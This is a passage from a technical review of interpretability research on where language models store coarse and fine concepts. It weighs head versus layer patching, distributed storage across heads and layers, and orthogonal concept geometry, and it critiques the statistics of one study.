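Each concept now has two centres of gravity, one from patching heads and one from patching layers. Almeida and colleagues compared them with a one-sided paired t-test, which takes the difference between the two centres for each concept and tests whether the head centre is, on average, significantly earlier than the layer centre.

The test is based on the idea that a transformer has its own hierarchy, with layers as the coarse units and heads as the fine ones. If this hierarchy were linked to the hierarchy of concepts, the centres from heads should come before those from layers, just as finer concepts come before coarser ones. If the hierarchies were not linked, the two centres should be about the same, because heads are part of a layer and should behave like it. Almeida and colleagues therefore expected either low p-values throughout or no significant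 difference.

The head centre and the layer centre differ in all 18 cases, but not always in the same direction. On a one-sided test, the p-value is below 0.01 in eight cases, where the head centre is earlier. It is above 0.999 in the other ten, which means that the head centre is reliably later, not that the two centres coincide.

In both Gemma models, the head centres come later for all three categories. In Llama-2-7B, Mistral and Llama-3.2-3B, they come earlier for animals and trees but later for food. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they come earlier for animals and food but later for trees. Three models from two companies would be unlikely to share a pattern by chance, but Almeida and colleagues don't discuss what could cause it.

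A concept's head centre may be later than its layer centre because the two kinds of patch affect different numbers of heads. A patch to the residual stream at layer 8 changes what every head above layer 8 can copy from the noun, so its effect can be large even if the heads that do the copying are all in layers 15 to 20. A patch to one head's value vector changes only what that head copies. This wouldn't explain the eight cases in which the head centre comes first.

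The p-values also don't measure how far apart the centres are. A difference of half a layer can be as statistically significant as one of ten layers if it is consistent enough. In their *Responsible NLP Checklist*, a form with standard questions about methods, Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026) answered a question about descriptive statistics, such as error bars, by saying that they focused mainly on inferential statistics.

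### From inconsistent heads to distributed concepts

The argument for distribution starts from these results. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Patching one head at a time gives no consistent order of fine and coarse concepts across models and categories.
2. Patching whole layers gives a fairly consistent order, with fine concepts first.
3. A layer contains its heads. What holds for the layer should therefore also show up in its parts, unless the concept needs the entire layer.
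4. The comparison between head centres and layer centres should then show one clear trend. Instead it splits eight to ten.
5. If a single head held a concept, patching that head would change the answer enough to produce a clear trend. So a single head's effect is too small.
6. The model therefore stores concepts across heads.

Almeida and colleagues concede that several heads might each encode the whole concept. If so, patching any one of them should raise the logit of "yellow", and the method would correctly identify each as a place where the concept is stored. They prefer the view that each head contributes only a part, so patching one head has too little effect for the method to detect. They describe a "tug-of-war" between the effect of one head and the distribution of the concept over many, and they decide in favour of distribution because the t-tests show no clear trend.

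Almeida and colleagues give two further reasons to expect concepts to be spread across heads. Factual knowledge may be harder to locate in smaller parts of a model, and a model may contain several mechanisms that compete to determine the answer. The second reason doesn't necessarily imply that concepts are spread out, since *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that a few specialised heads contribute most to such a competition. Almeida and colleagues also say that patching several heads at once would test their view more directly.

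### Heads that matter only as a group

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used questions about typical colours to run a comparison of this kind on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The model receives a picture of a blue strawberry and has to answer either what colour this strawberry is or what colour strawberries usually are. The second answer, "red", is a stored property of a familiar thing, like "yellow" for turmeric, and has to come from what the model learned in training.

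To find the heads that matter for this answer, Lietzow and colleagues patched each head's output between the two questions while keeping the picture the same. They then zeroed the selected heads' outputs, first one at a time and then all together, and counted how often the model switched from "red" to "blue". They used only pictures for which the unmodified model answered both questions correctly.

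In Qwen-VL 7B, switching off all 21 selected heads changed the answer in 68.4 percent of cases, while switching off only the most important head changed it in 9.4 percent. Of the answers that changed when the whole group was off, 85.5 percent stayed the same whichever single head was switched off. In such cases, removing one head still narrowed the correct colour's lead by between 0.2 and 1.7 logits. This is how step 5 of the argument would look in practice, with each head contributing to the answer but usually too little to change it alone.

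The result was very different for PaliGemma 3B, which builds on Gemma 2. One of its eight selected heads changed the answer in 58.7 percent of cases by itself, compared with 95.9 percent for all eight together. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the degree of redundancy depends on the architecture. If the same is true of concepts in text, the number of heads that share a concept may also vary by architecture.

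This experiment is only indirect evidence about storage. Lietzow and colleagues intervened at the last position, where the model produces its answer, rather than at the noun. Many of the heads they found seem to control which information reaches the answer without writing the colour themselves. The 21 heads are also fewer than 3 percent of the 784 in Qwen-VL 7B, so "across heads" here means across a small group.

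Attention heads are often redundant in other settings too. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, cites a finding that 70 to 90 percent of BERT's heads can be removed with little loss of performance, although a few are critical. Patching may also miss some of the heads that represent a concept. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), the heads that represented a concept in the same way across question formats hardly overlapped with those that patching identified.

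A single head might also be the wrong place to look for a more basic reason, which is that a head is a unit of the architecture, and training need not give each head one job. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested this on a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, trained so that only a few are necessary for any given input. Because the matrices cover all the heads in a layer, a piece can lie within one head or extend over several.

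Every piece that computes queries and keys was spread across more than one head, and the pieces for value vectors seemed to be spread similarly. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as weak evidence, because a piece can have weights in a head without doing anything important there. They therefore also tested a specific behaviour. Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token, and in this model one head in the second layer put about 60 percent of its attention on that token. When they removed a single query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in that head and in all the other heads that had attended strongly to recent tokens.

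So several heads shared one job. One of them also shared a second job with other heads, which was to attend back to punctuation and other boundaries. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a possible benefit. Each head can read only a small part of the residual stream, and the heads that attended to recent tokens mostly read different parts, so together they could copy more information than a single head could. The same reasoning would apply to a concept with many properties, such as turmeric, which has a colour, a taste and an origin. But the model is about 20 times smaller than the smallest one in the study of hierarchies, and these jobs concern which tokens a head attends to, not which category a noun belongs to.

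### Several routes to the same fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) provides the most detailed independent support for distributed storage, though it concerns layers and facts rather than heads and categories. Hochman and colleagues asked how many layers have to process a name before the model can recall a fact about its bearer. For example, the model should complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They tested 2,000 such prompts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

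They first looked for the layer after which the name needs no more processing, using an operation they call lock. Lock copies the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into all higher layers at the same positions, so the later layers can still use these vectors but can't change them. The path ends at the earliest layer where the vectors can be locked and the model still answers "German". On average, this was layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen.

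A second operation, isolate, tests which of the earlier layers are necessary. It uses another prompt of the same form, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". The experimenter chooses a few layers and passes the vectors for Merkel through only these layers, so that the output of one chosen layer becomes the input of the next. The layers in between receive the vectors for Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need to process Merkel's name in the skipped layers.

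Hochman and colleagues search for a short path by skipping as many layers as possible at each step. In their example, jumping from the initial vector straight to layer 5 fails because the model outputs "English", but jumping to layer 4 works. From layer 4, the search can then jump to layer 8. Removing any layer from the resulting path would lose the answer.

The paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial vector as a step. If facts were stored in one place, a single layer should often be enough. About 33 percent of the paths in Llama and 79 percent of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer, so the layers that contribute to a fact don't always form a continuous block.

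Next, Hochman and colleagues let the search continue past the layer where the first path ended. It found another path to the right answer in 80.1 percent of cases in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. These paths were longer and deeper, and they skipped many more layers. The last row of the table shows how often the model failed when it received only the final vector of a path.

| | Llama, first path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, first path | Qwen, alternative |
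|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average last layer | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Average number of steps | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Failures with the final vector alone | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |

The failures show that one vector at one layer often doesn't hold a complete fact, even at the end of a path. In those cases, later positions also need information that attention copies from the name at earlier layers. The final vector was still necessary. When Hochman and colleagues replaced it and all the vectors above it with those for another name, the model lost the answer in more than 94 percent of cases.

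In about a third of the prompts, Hochman and colleagues could combine the beginning of the first path with the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer. This suggests that different sequences of layers can serve the same function. They infer that models store knowledge across the parameters of several layers, which may also explain why the layer identified by patching is often not the best one to edit.

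If concepts behave like facts, this evidence makes a single location for "tea" or "beverage" unlikely. But it doesn't show whether concepts are spread across heads, because each step in a path is a whole layer, with all its heads and its MLP. A path of six layers could run through one crucial head in each layer or through every head.

Hochman and colleagues also caution that their interventions show only that a model can retrieve a fact through the alternative paths, not that it does so in a normal run. The deeper layers might contain leftovers from training that have no effect unless an experimenter blocks the usual route. But their search may well miss other paths, because it tries only one jump sequence at a time and looks for only two kinds of path.

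The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When Hochman and colleagues gave the skipped layers an earlier vector for Merkel instead of the vectors for Gates, the number of steps hardly changed, but in Llama the average last layer of the alternative paths rose from 13.9 to 17.7. The amount of processing a fact needs therefore seems more stable than the layer where that processing ends.

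Hochman and colleagues observed that broad attributes, such as the continent a place is on, sometimes required fewer layers than specific ones, such as the location of a company's headquarters. This contrast is close to the one between coarse and fine concepts, and it would fit the idea that coarse information is simpler to retrieve. But the ranking of the attributes differed between the two models, and also between the first and alternative paths within a model, so the researchers treat these examples as anecdotal.

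## The case that coarse and fine concepts share layers and differ in direction

A residual-stream vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so it can represent many concepts at once. On the third view, models represent all the levels of a hierarchy in the same layer, with each level in its own direction.

### One direction for beverages, another for tea

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what such an arrangement should look like. They studied the last step of a model, which turns its final vector into logits. Each token has an unembedding vector, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final vector (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates).

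They define a hierarchy through sets of words: "mammal" is below "animal" if every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal. They then require each concept's direction to change that concept and nothing else. Moving the final vector along the animal direction should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't change the odds of a mammal against a bird. If it did, the direction would mix two levels. From this requirement they derive a simple rule, which is that the difference between a finer concept's vector and its parent's vector is orthogonal (at right angles) to the parent's vector:

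(child − parent) · parent = 0

An example with only two dimensions shows how this works. Suppose that the concept vectors are

beverage = (3, 0), tea = (3, 3), coffee = (3, −3)

The difference between tea and beverage is (0, 3), and its dot product with beverage is 0 × 3 + 3 × 0 = 0. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" have unembedding vectors equal to their concept vectors. Adding the beverage vector to the model's final vector then raises both logits by 9, so the odds between the two words stay the same. Adding (0, 3) instead raises the "tea" logit by 9 and lowers the "coffee" logit by 9, without moving the final vector along the beverage direction. The vector (3, 3) encodes both levels, because its first coordinate identifies a beverage and its second shows which one.

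Park and colleagues tested the rule on 957 WordNet concepts in Google's Gemma. They first whitened the unembedding vectors, transforming the space so that its coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance, and then estimated a vector for each concept. The difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's vector was nearly orthogonal to the parent's vector (their cosine was close to 0), as the rule requires.

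The result depends on whitening, because the model's probabilities don't determine these angles. Stretching the unembedding space and compensating in the final vectors changes the angles but leaves every prediction the same. Park and colleagues also say they don't address the model's internal structure, so their result shows that coarse and fine concepts can share one space at the output, but not whether they share the layers before it.

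### Random concepts can be orthogonal too

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges the result because almost everything in such a space is orthogonal. In 2,048 dimensions, the size of the vectors in Gemma 2B, two random vectors typically have a cosine of only about ±0.02. The critics found the same geometry when they replaced meaningful concepts with random groups of words and, after whitening, even in untrained unembeddings. They call the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

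The same objection applies to a second result. Park and colleagues had found that alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a simplex, a shape like a triangle or tetrahedron with one alternative at each corner. But random groups of words form simplices as well. An earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, adds the example of joy and sadness, whose vectors were also orthogonal, although opposites might be expected to point in opposite directions.

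In an online reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and he added some. When he gave each concept a random parent instead of its true one, the cosines were no longer zero. He argues that high dimensions alone can't explain the original pattern, because they would have produced zero cosines for the random parents too.

A small calculation shows how both sides can be right. In this example, ten words have mutually orthogonal vectors of length 1, so their arrangement carries no meaning. The parent is the average of all ten vectors, and the child is the average of any four of them. The dot product of the parent with itself is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the dot product of the child with the parent is 4 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.1. The difference between child and parent is therefore exactly orthogonal to the parent, even though the grouping is arbitrary. If the child's four words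 instead come from outside the parent's ten, the cosine between that difference and the parent is about −0.53.

So the test can detect that one set of words contains another, but that nesting may come from how the experimenter chose the sets. Random parents give a different result because they remove the nesting. A stricter control keeps the nesting and removes the meaning, for example by shuffling the unembedding vectors among the words. Park added this baseline too, but in the calculation above, shuffling would leave the cosine at zero. Orthogonality between nested concepts is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy.

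Training may also produce near-orthogonality for reasons largely unrelated to hierarchies. According to *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), a model fitting its training data must often keep the probabilities of one concept almost unchanged when a different concept changes. This keeps certain dot products small, so the unembedding vectors of different concepts often end up nearly orthogonal.

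### A hierarchy from word statistics

Even if a model does learn a hierarchical geometry, it may not need a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive the geometry from how often words appear near each other. They start from a score for each pair of words:

M = (P(both) − P(first) × P(second)) / (½ × (P(both) + P(first) × P(second)))

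P(both) is the probability that the two words occur close together, and the other two terms are the words' separate probabilities. The score is 0 when the words appear together as often as chance would predict. On average, it falls as the number of steps between the words in WordNet increases. For instance, "tree" and "plant" appear together more often than "tree" and "organism".

For their example tree of organisms, Nava and Wyart fit the decline with the formula 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps. The formula gives a score of about 0.57 at one step, 0.17 at two and 0.01 at four.

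Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, essentially builds these vectors from the strongest patterns in the matrix of scores. Nava and Wyart prove that broad contrasts make stronger patterns than fine ones in an idealised tree where each concept has two children. The four words at the bottom of their example, "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", illustrate why. The strength of a contrast is a word's score with itself, plus its scores with other words on the same side, minus its scores with words on the other side. For plants against animals, this is 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 ≈ 2.11. For birds against fish, it is 1.967 − 0.166 ≈ 1.80.

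This coarse-to-fine order ranks patterns within a single set of vectors by how much of the variation among words they account for. The broad contrast between plants and animals comes first because it accounts for more of that variation than finer contrasts do, not because a model computes it in an earlier layer.

Nava and Wyart checked the prediction on many trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet. The unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B matched the predicted patterns much better than after random relabelling. This test compares vectors for individual words instead of averages over nested groups, so it avoids the problem with Park and colleagues' test. The match is good evidence that the arrangement of the unembedding vectors reflects the hierarchy.

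They also ran Park and colleagues' test on Gemma's vectors and on vectors computed from the formula alone. In both sets, the difference between child and parent was nearly orthogonal to the parent, while random parents gave clearly different angles. A model could therefore acquire this geometry just by learning which words occur together. However, the theory covers word2vec, not transformer training, and the test on Gemma covers only its output vectors, for words with a single meaning in the sample.

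### Inside the network

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) extends the measurement to the layers before the output. At every layer, the difference between child and parent was approximately orthogonal to the parent. The cosine between child and parent averaged about 0.72 across layers and WordNet pairs, close to the 0.71 between tea and beverage in the example above. If the difference is exactly orthogonal to the parent, a cosine of 0.72 means the child-specific part of a vector is about as long as the part it shares with its parent.

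This is the most direct evidence that coarse and fine concepts coexist throughout the network, but it has two weaknesses. If the orthogonality came partly from nested averages, that alone would make it appear at every layer. An angle, like a probe's accuracy, also shows only what is present, not what later layers use.

The study of chains such as Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia by Sakata and colleagues measures both presence and use. It also includes names of several tokens, which Park and colleagues' method can't handle. Sakata and colleagues call their own method linear hierarchical encoding and apply it to each domain separately:

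1. Take the child's vector at its last token in one layer, and the parent's vector, averaged over its tokens, in a later layer.
2. Approximate the model's computation between the two with a linear map, parent ≈ W × child + b. Eight examples are enough to estimate W and b for one step, such as from countries to regions.
3. Run an approximate inverse of the map to carry the parent's vector back to the child's layer, and average over examples. The result is a direction for a concept such as "part of Asia".
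4. Compare a new child's vector with the directions of all possible parents, and choose the parent with the largest dot product.

Sakata and colleagues split the data by branch. For locations, they learned the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They kept only relations the model got right in a multiple-choice test. Accuracy is the share of children for which the method identifies the right parent. Causality is the share of interventions that make a substitute parent more probable than the original.

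The table compares the four models on the examples they share. Each cell gives accuracy followed by causality, averaged over the levels of the hierarchy.

| Model | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
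| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

Parent concepts can be read from their children's vectors in every domain, though least accurately for research topics. Changing the directions often affects the output too, but much less reliably. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the method finds the right parent 80 percent of the time, but changing the direction succeeds only 12 percent of the time. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the information this model uses to answer may not be linear.

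The gap between accuracy and causality widens when a map from one domain is applied to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy remains fairly high for many pairs of domains, while causality drops sharply, in some cases almost to zero. The information that can be read from the vectors is therefore partly common to all domains, but the directions that change the model's answer are mostly specific to one domain.

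These directions take up a small part of the space. Scores peaked when Sakata and colleagues limited the inverse map to about 150 to 250 of the vector's 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting was 160 of 4,096, or about 4 percent. Within a branch such as Asia, the two directions of greatest variation among the concept vectors often separated the levels of the hierarchy. Because all these vectors belong to one layer's space, this is the kind of arrangement the third view describes.

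Sakata and colleagues searched for the pair of layers that gave the best average score and used the same pair for every step:

| Model | Layer for the child | Layer for the parent | Layers in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 15 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 21 | 32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 | 27 | 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 25 | 28 | 40 |

The parent's layer is later than the child's in each model. This order reflects the steps of answering a question, because the method is designed to map a child to the parent that the model will name next. It need not mean that models store concepts in fine-to-coarse order. The inverse map then makes the parent readable in the child's layer. Eastern Asia is both the parent of Japan and the child of Asia, and the method reads it at both layers, depending on the step.

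They also report accuracy and causality separately for each level of the hierarchy, correcting accuracy for chance because it is easier to guess one of five continents than one of more than a hundred countries. But a better score for continents than for countries would show only which relation is easier to recover at the chosen layers, not which concept the model represents first. Finding an order would require repeating the search for each level and comparing the best layers.

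The experiment is also limited because each step starts from a different name. For Cairo, the method correctly finds Egypt, Northern Africa and Africa, but it finds Africa from the vector for Northern Africa, not the one for Cairo. The steps can also fail independently. The method places the Chinese city of Leping in India, yet gets the next two steps, Eastern Asia and Asia, right. So the experiment shows that one layer can hold the relations at every level, but not that a single vector in that layer contains the whole chain.

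### Category membership mixed with similarity

If categories have their own directions, it should be possible to change membership in a category without changing anything else. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025) tested this in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* with questions about invented properties. For example, given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable? A model that uses the category should answer yes for robins and no for orchids. Because "daxable" has no meaning, the model can't recall the answer.

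Four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters gave the answer implied by category membership for 79 to 90 percent of pairs, depending on the model and the set of pairs. They were also more likely to extend a category's property to things that resemble the category, including nonmembers, such as bees for the category "bird".

To find out what the models use internally, Rodriguez and colleagues applied distributed alignment search, a form of patching that changes only part of a vector. An algorithm learns a rotation of the activations and a subspace (a set of directions) that should encode whether the second noun is a kind of the first. The experimenter then replaces only the orchid prompt's values in this subspace with those from the robin prompt. If the subspace encodes category membership, the model's answer should change from no to yes.

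The intervention worked best at the last token of the second noun, at layer 10 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and in layers 10 to 20 in Gemma-2-9B-IT. It worked poorly at the first noun, as expected, because the model hasn't reached the second noun there. As a control, the researchers trained the same method to produce the unrelated words "chart" and "view" instead of yes and no. The control scored lower throughout, which suggests the method found something in the model and didn't just learn to produce the right output.

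Next, they tested the learned subspace on cases where category membership and similarity don't match, such as members that don't resemble their category and non-members that do. They used two measures of similarity, one based on the contexts in which words occur and the other on human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. The scores are the highest shares of interventions that had the expected effect.

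| Similarity measure and test cases | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context, mixed cases | 86% | 90% | 87% | 88% |
| Context, conflicting cases | 81% | 85% | 82% | 85% |
| Human, mixed cases | 80% | 85% | 80% | 83% |
| Human, conflicting cases | 63% | 67% | 63% | 65% |

With the human measure, the score falls by 17 or 18 percentage points in every model, and Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category and similarity are "fundamentally entangled". With the measure based on contexts, the score falls by only 3 to 5 points, so the strength of this conclusion depends on the measure of similarity. With both measures, the subspace falls short of the clean membership test that Park and colleagues' rule describes.

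Coarse and fine concepts could also share a layer without each having a single direction. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) treats a concept as a region bounded by attributes. "Bird" might require that something can fly, has feathers and lays eggs, and "eagle" might add that it can hunt. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and a vector belongs to a concept if it exceeds the threshold along the direction of each of the concept's attributes. The finer concept has more conditions, so its region lies inside that of the coarser one.

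This account could explain why similarity interferes with judgments of membership, since a bee meets two of the three conditions for a bird. But it shows no more than Park and colleagues' version about where in the network a hierarchy arises, because Xiong's tests on five WordNet domains use vectors from the last layer.

### What patching should find if levels share layers

Patching a whole vector transfers every level at once, so the third view predicts that coarse and fine information can be recovered at largely the same layers. It doesn't require a fixed order between the two kinds of information. The view doesn't by itself predict the fine-first order that Almeida and colleagues found in 66 percent of layer comparisons, but it is compatible with that result.

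Separating the levels would require patching one direction at a time. In the two-dimensional example, if the vector is (3, 3) at "tea" and (0, 1) at the target noun, replacing the whole target vector gives (3, 3), while replacing only its beverage component gives (3, 1). Patching each component separately at every layer would produce one curve per level for the same noun. Rodriguez and colleagues patched subspaces layer by layer, but for a single relation, not for two levels of one hierarchy. Sakata and colleagues had directions for several levels, but changed them at all layers at once.

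The third view is compatible with ordered layers because components can grow at different rates. The vector at "tea" could be (1, 3) after layer 4 and (3, 3) after layer 12, where the first number is the coarse beverage component and the second is the fine component. Both layers would contain both components, and the two would stay orthogonal, but the fine component would reach full strength first. Measuring only the angles between directions would miss this difference in timing.

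The shared-layer view is also compatible with storage across heads, because different heads can copy different directions from the same vector without any one of them copying the entire hierarchy. In the four models that Sakata and colleagues studied, one head's value vector has 128 numbers. The best subspace for hierarchies had 128 dimensions in the smallest model and 160 to 256 in the other three, so no single head in those three could copy the whole subspace. A head could still copy "beverage", because one concept needs only one direction.

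## Does the layer result show an order of storage?

Almeida and colleagues measured the layer at which swapping one noun's vector for another's most raises the logit of an answer token such as "yellow". They take a later centre of gravity to mean that the model stores the concept in higher layers, but storage is only one possible reason why finer concepts tended to have earlier centres. The centres also depend on when the model reads the noun, on which property the prompt is about and perhaps on how common the noun is. Almeida and colleagues also calculated their p-values as if related comparisons were independent.

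### A patch carries everything computed so far

The layer at which patching has an effect is ambiguous evidence of where a concept is stored, as the first and last layers show. After the first layer, the vector at "turmeric" contains little more than the identity of the word. Placing it at "cherry" is therefore almost the same as typing "The color of a turmeric is". If the remaining layers then retrieve the colour of turmeric, the logit of "yellow" rises, even though the patched vector may not have contained the colour yet. After the last layer, the vector contains everything the model has computed about turmeric, but patching it has no effect because no attention head is left to copy information from that position to the end of the sentence.

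The effect at layer ℓ therefore depends on both what layers 1 to ℓ have added to the vector and how the layers above ℓ use it. For a familiar noun, the effect could be high from the first layer and fall only after the attention heads have taken information from the noun's vector.

Suppose a model has retrieved all its stored information about both "omelette" and "dish" by layer 4. Its heads copy from "omelette" in layer 9 and from "dish" in layer 13. Patches then work equally well at layers 1 to 8 for "omelette" and at layers 1 to 12 for "dish". Small random differences decide which five layers have the largest effects, so on average the centre of gravity lies in the middle of each range, at 4.5 for "omelette" and 6.5 for "dish". The finer noun's centre is two layers earlier, although the model retrieved the information about both nouns in the same layers.

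Real curves are probably less flat. The heads can copy "yellow" from the source sentence to "turmeric" over several layers, so the effect may rise before it falls. That rise would show when the model processes the sentence about turmeric, but it wouldn't show where the weights store the concept.

Almeida and colleagues average the token vectors of nouns that span several tokens, which adds another distortion. In the lowest layers, the average of "ome" and "lette" doesn't correspond to any word, so patches there may fail, which would move the centre of gravity later. Models tend to split rare words more often, and fine nouns are often rarer than coarse ones, so this distortion would tend to make fine concepts appear in later layers, the opposite of what the study found.

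### A colour is not a category

The answer token in each prompt is a property of the noun, such as "yellow" for turmeric or "brown" for a bagel. Neither colour identifies a spice or a bread. A patch that makes "yellow" more likely shows that the model can get a colour from the vector, but not that it has classified turmeric as a spice or a food.

This matters more for coarse concepts than for fine ones. The depth of "dish" comes from nouns such as "omelette", which is usually yellow, but the depth of "food" comes from nouns such as "dish" and "beverage", and a beverage can be almost any colour. One annotator checked the whole dataset and found that fewer than 4 percent of the answer tokens needed correction, but the check was for whether the answer was consistent with the patched prompt, not whether the noun had a typical colour.

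Fine concepts could appear at earlier layers than coarse ones even if the model stores both in the same place, because some nouns lack a clear value for the property being tested. If a noun has no typical colour, for example, patching it has little effect at any layer, so noise determines which five layers are counted. In a 32-layer model, five layers chosen at random have an average position of 16.5. Suppose that nouns with a clear colour have an average position of 8, and that half of the nouns for a coarse concept have no clear colour. The coarse concept then gets a depth of about 12, while a fine concept whose nouns all have clear colours gets a depth of 8.

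This explanation works only if the clear cases have their centres of gravity in the lower half of the network. Almeida and colleagues report neither these centres nor the effect sizes, so readers can't tell whether coarse nouns had weaker effects.

A model can also learn a property without learning a category, as Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) showed with invented words in *Latent Taxonomies*. They arranged eight entities in a tree with three levels of branching and gave each group some shared properties. They then mixed sentences about these properties into the training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. One additional property appeared with only a single entity. The models also predicted it for that entity's closest relative, more strongly than they predicted properties of entities in other categories. Without the shared properties in the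 training text, this difference disappeared.

Given the same data, however, larger models generalised less along the tree. Within the Pythia family, larger models memorised individual facts faster but were slower to extend them to related entities. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on grouping entities because they can store each fact separately. If a model has learned turmeric's colour as a separate fact, patching for "yellow" may locate that fact without revealing anything about the category of spices.

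### Forty-five pairs but only six parents

The statistical tests count each pair of a concept and its hypernym as a separate observation, but the 45 tree pairs come from only six sub-hierarchies and the 49 food pairs from eight. The 16 animal sub-hierarchies average 8.1875 direct hyponyms, which gives 131 pairs. The percentages for Llama-2-7B, Mistral and Gemma-2-9B fit 142 pairs, and Almeida and colleagues don't explain the difference.

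All the hyponyms in a sub-hierarchy are compared with the same hypernym, so a single error in the hypernym's layer can affect every pair. Suppose five kinds of dish have centres at layers 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, and "dish" is at layer 11. The order is then mixed. If noise moves "dish" to 13.5, all five hyponyms come before it, and if noise moves it to 8.5, none do.

A stricter sign test would count each parent once, according to whether most of its hyponyms come earlier. Almeida and colleagues don't run this test, but the table shows the strongest result it could give with their numbers of sub-hierarchies.

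| Category | Parents | Pairs | Smallest possible p-value | Parents that must agree for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 6 | 45 | 1/64 ≈ 0.016 | 6 of 6 |
| Food | 8 | 49 | 1/256 ≈ 0.004 | 7 of 8 |
| Animals | 16 | 131 or 142 | 1/65,536 | 12 of 16 |

For trees, therefore, no result could reach the p < 0.01 in the study's main claim, and one parent with the opposite result would make the finding non-significant at 0.05. The published results aren't broken down by parent, so the test can't be run from them.

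A rougher correction is possible. If a parent and two of its children have centres drawn at random from the same distribution, each of the three is equally likely to be the latest. Both children then come before the parent one time in three, whereas two independent coin tosses both land heads one time in four. This corresponds to a correlation of 1/3 between the two comparisons. A standard formula for grouped data gives the equivalent number of independent pairs, where m is the average number of children per parent:

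effective pairs = pairs / (1 + (m − 1) × 1/3)

The 45 tree pairs then count as about 14 independent pairs, and the 49 food pairs as about 18. For food in Llama-2-7B, where the hyponym came first in 35 of 49 pairs, the binomial p-value rises from 0.002 to about 0.03. Across all 18 cases, the number of significant binomial results falls from 14 to about nine, including four of the six for food. The reversed order for trees in Llama-2-7B would also remain significant, with a p-value of about 0.02.

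These figures are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages and a simplified formula. A parent's centre averages several nouns and may vary less than the formula assumes, which would make the pairs more independent. Sub-hierarchies of unequal size would make the pairs less independent. The six models are also not independent replications, because they all received the same nouns and prompts, and two pairs of models each share a family. Evidence for a fine-first order remains after this correction in some models, especially the two Gemma models, but it is considerably weaker than the published p-values suggest.

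### Common words and reversed cases

Almeida and colleagues used the Brown corpus, about a million words of American English from 1961, to test whether word frequency could affect the order. They excluded trees because most of the tree names didn't appear in the corpus, which left 12 cases: animals and food in each of six models. Frequency was significantly associated with the order of storage in six of the 12, while chance alone would produce fewer than one on average at the 0.05 threshold. In four of those six cases, the hyponyms that came after their hypernym were the more frequent ones.

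They call the association weak and offer it as a possible reason why some hyponyms come late. But it could also explain why most hyponyms come early. Broad terms such as "food" are usually more common than narrow ones such as "omelette". If common nouns tend to have later centres, hypernyms will tend to come after their hyponyms even if the hierarchy has no effect on the order. Two of the six significant cases don't fit this pattern, so frequency is unlikely to explain everything. A proper test would compare fine and coarse nouns that are equally common.

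Single-word frequency may also be the wrong measure. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), models had to name the category of Italian nouns at one of two levels. They did better with 187 specific categories, such as "fir", than with 12 broad ones, such as "plant", although choosing from 12 options should be easier. One possible reason is that texts mention an example together with its specific category more often than with its broad one. The Brown corpus check on hyponym frequency doesn't measure how often two terms occur together.

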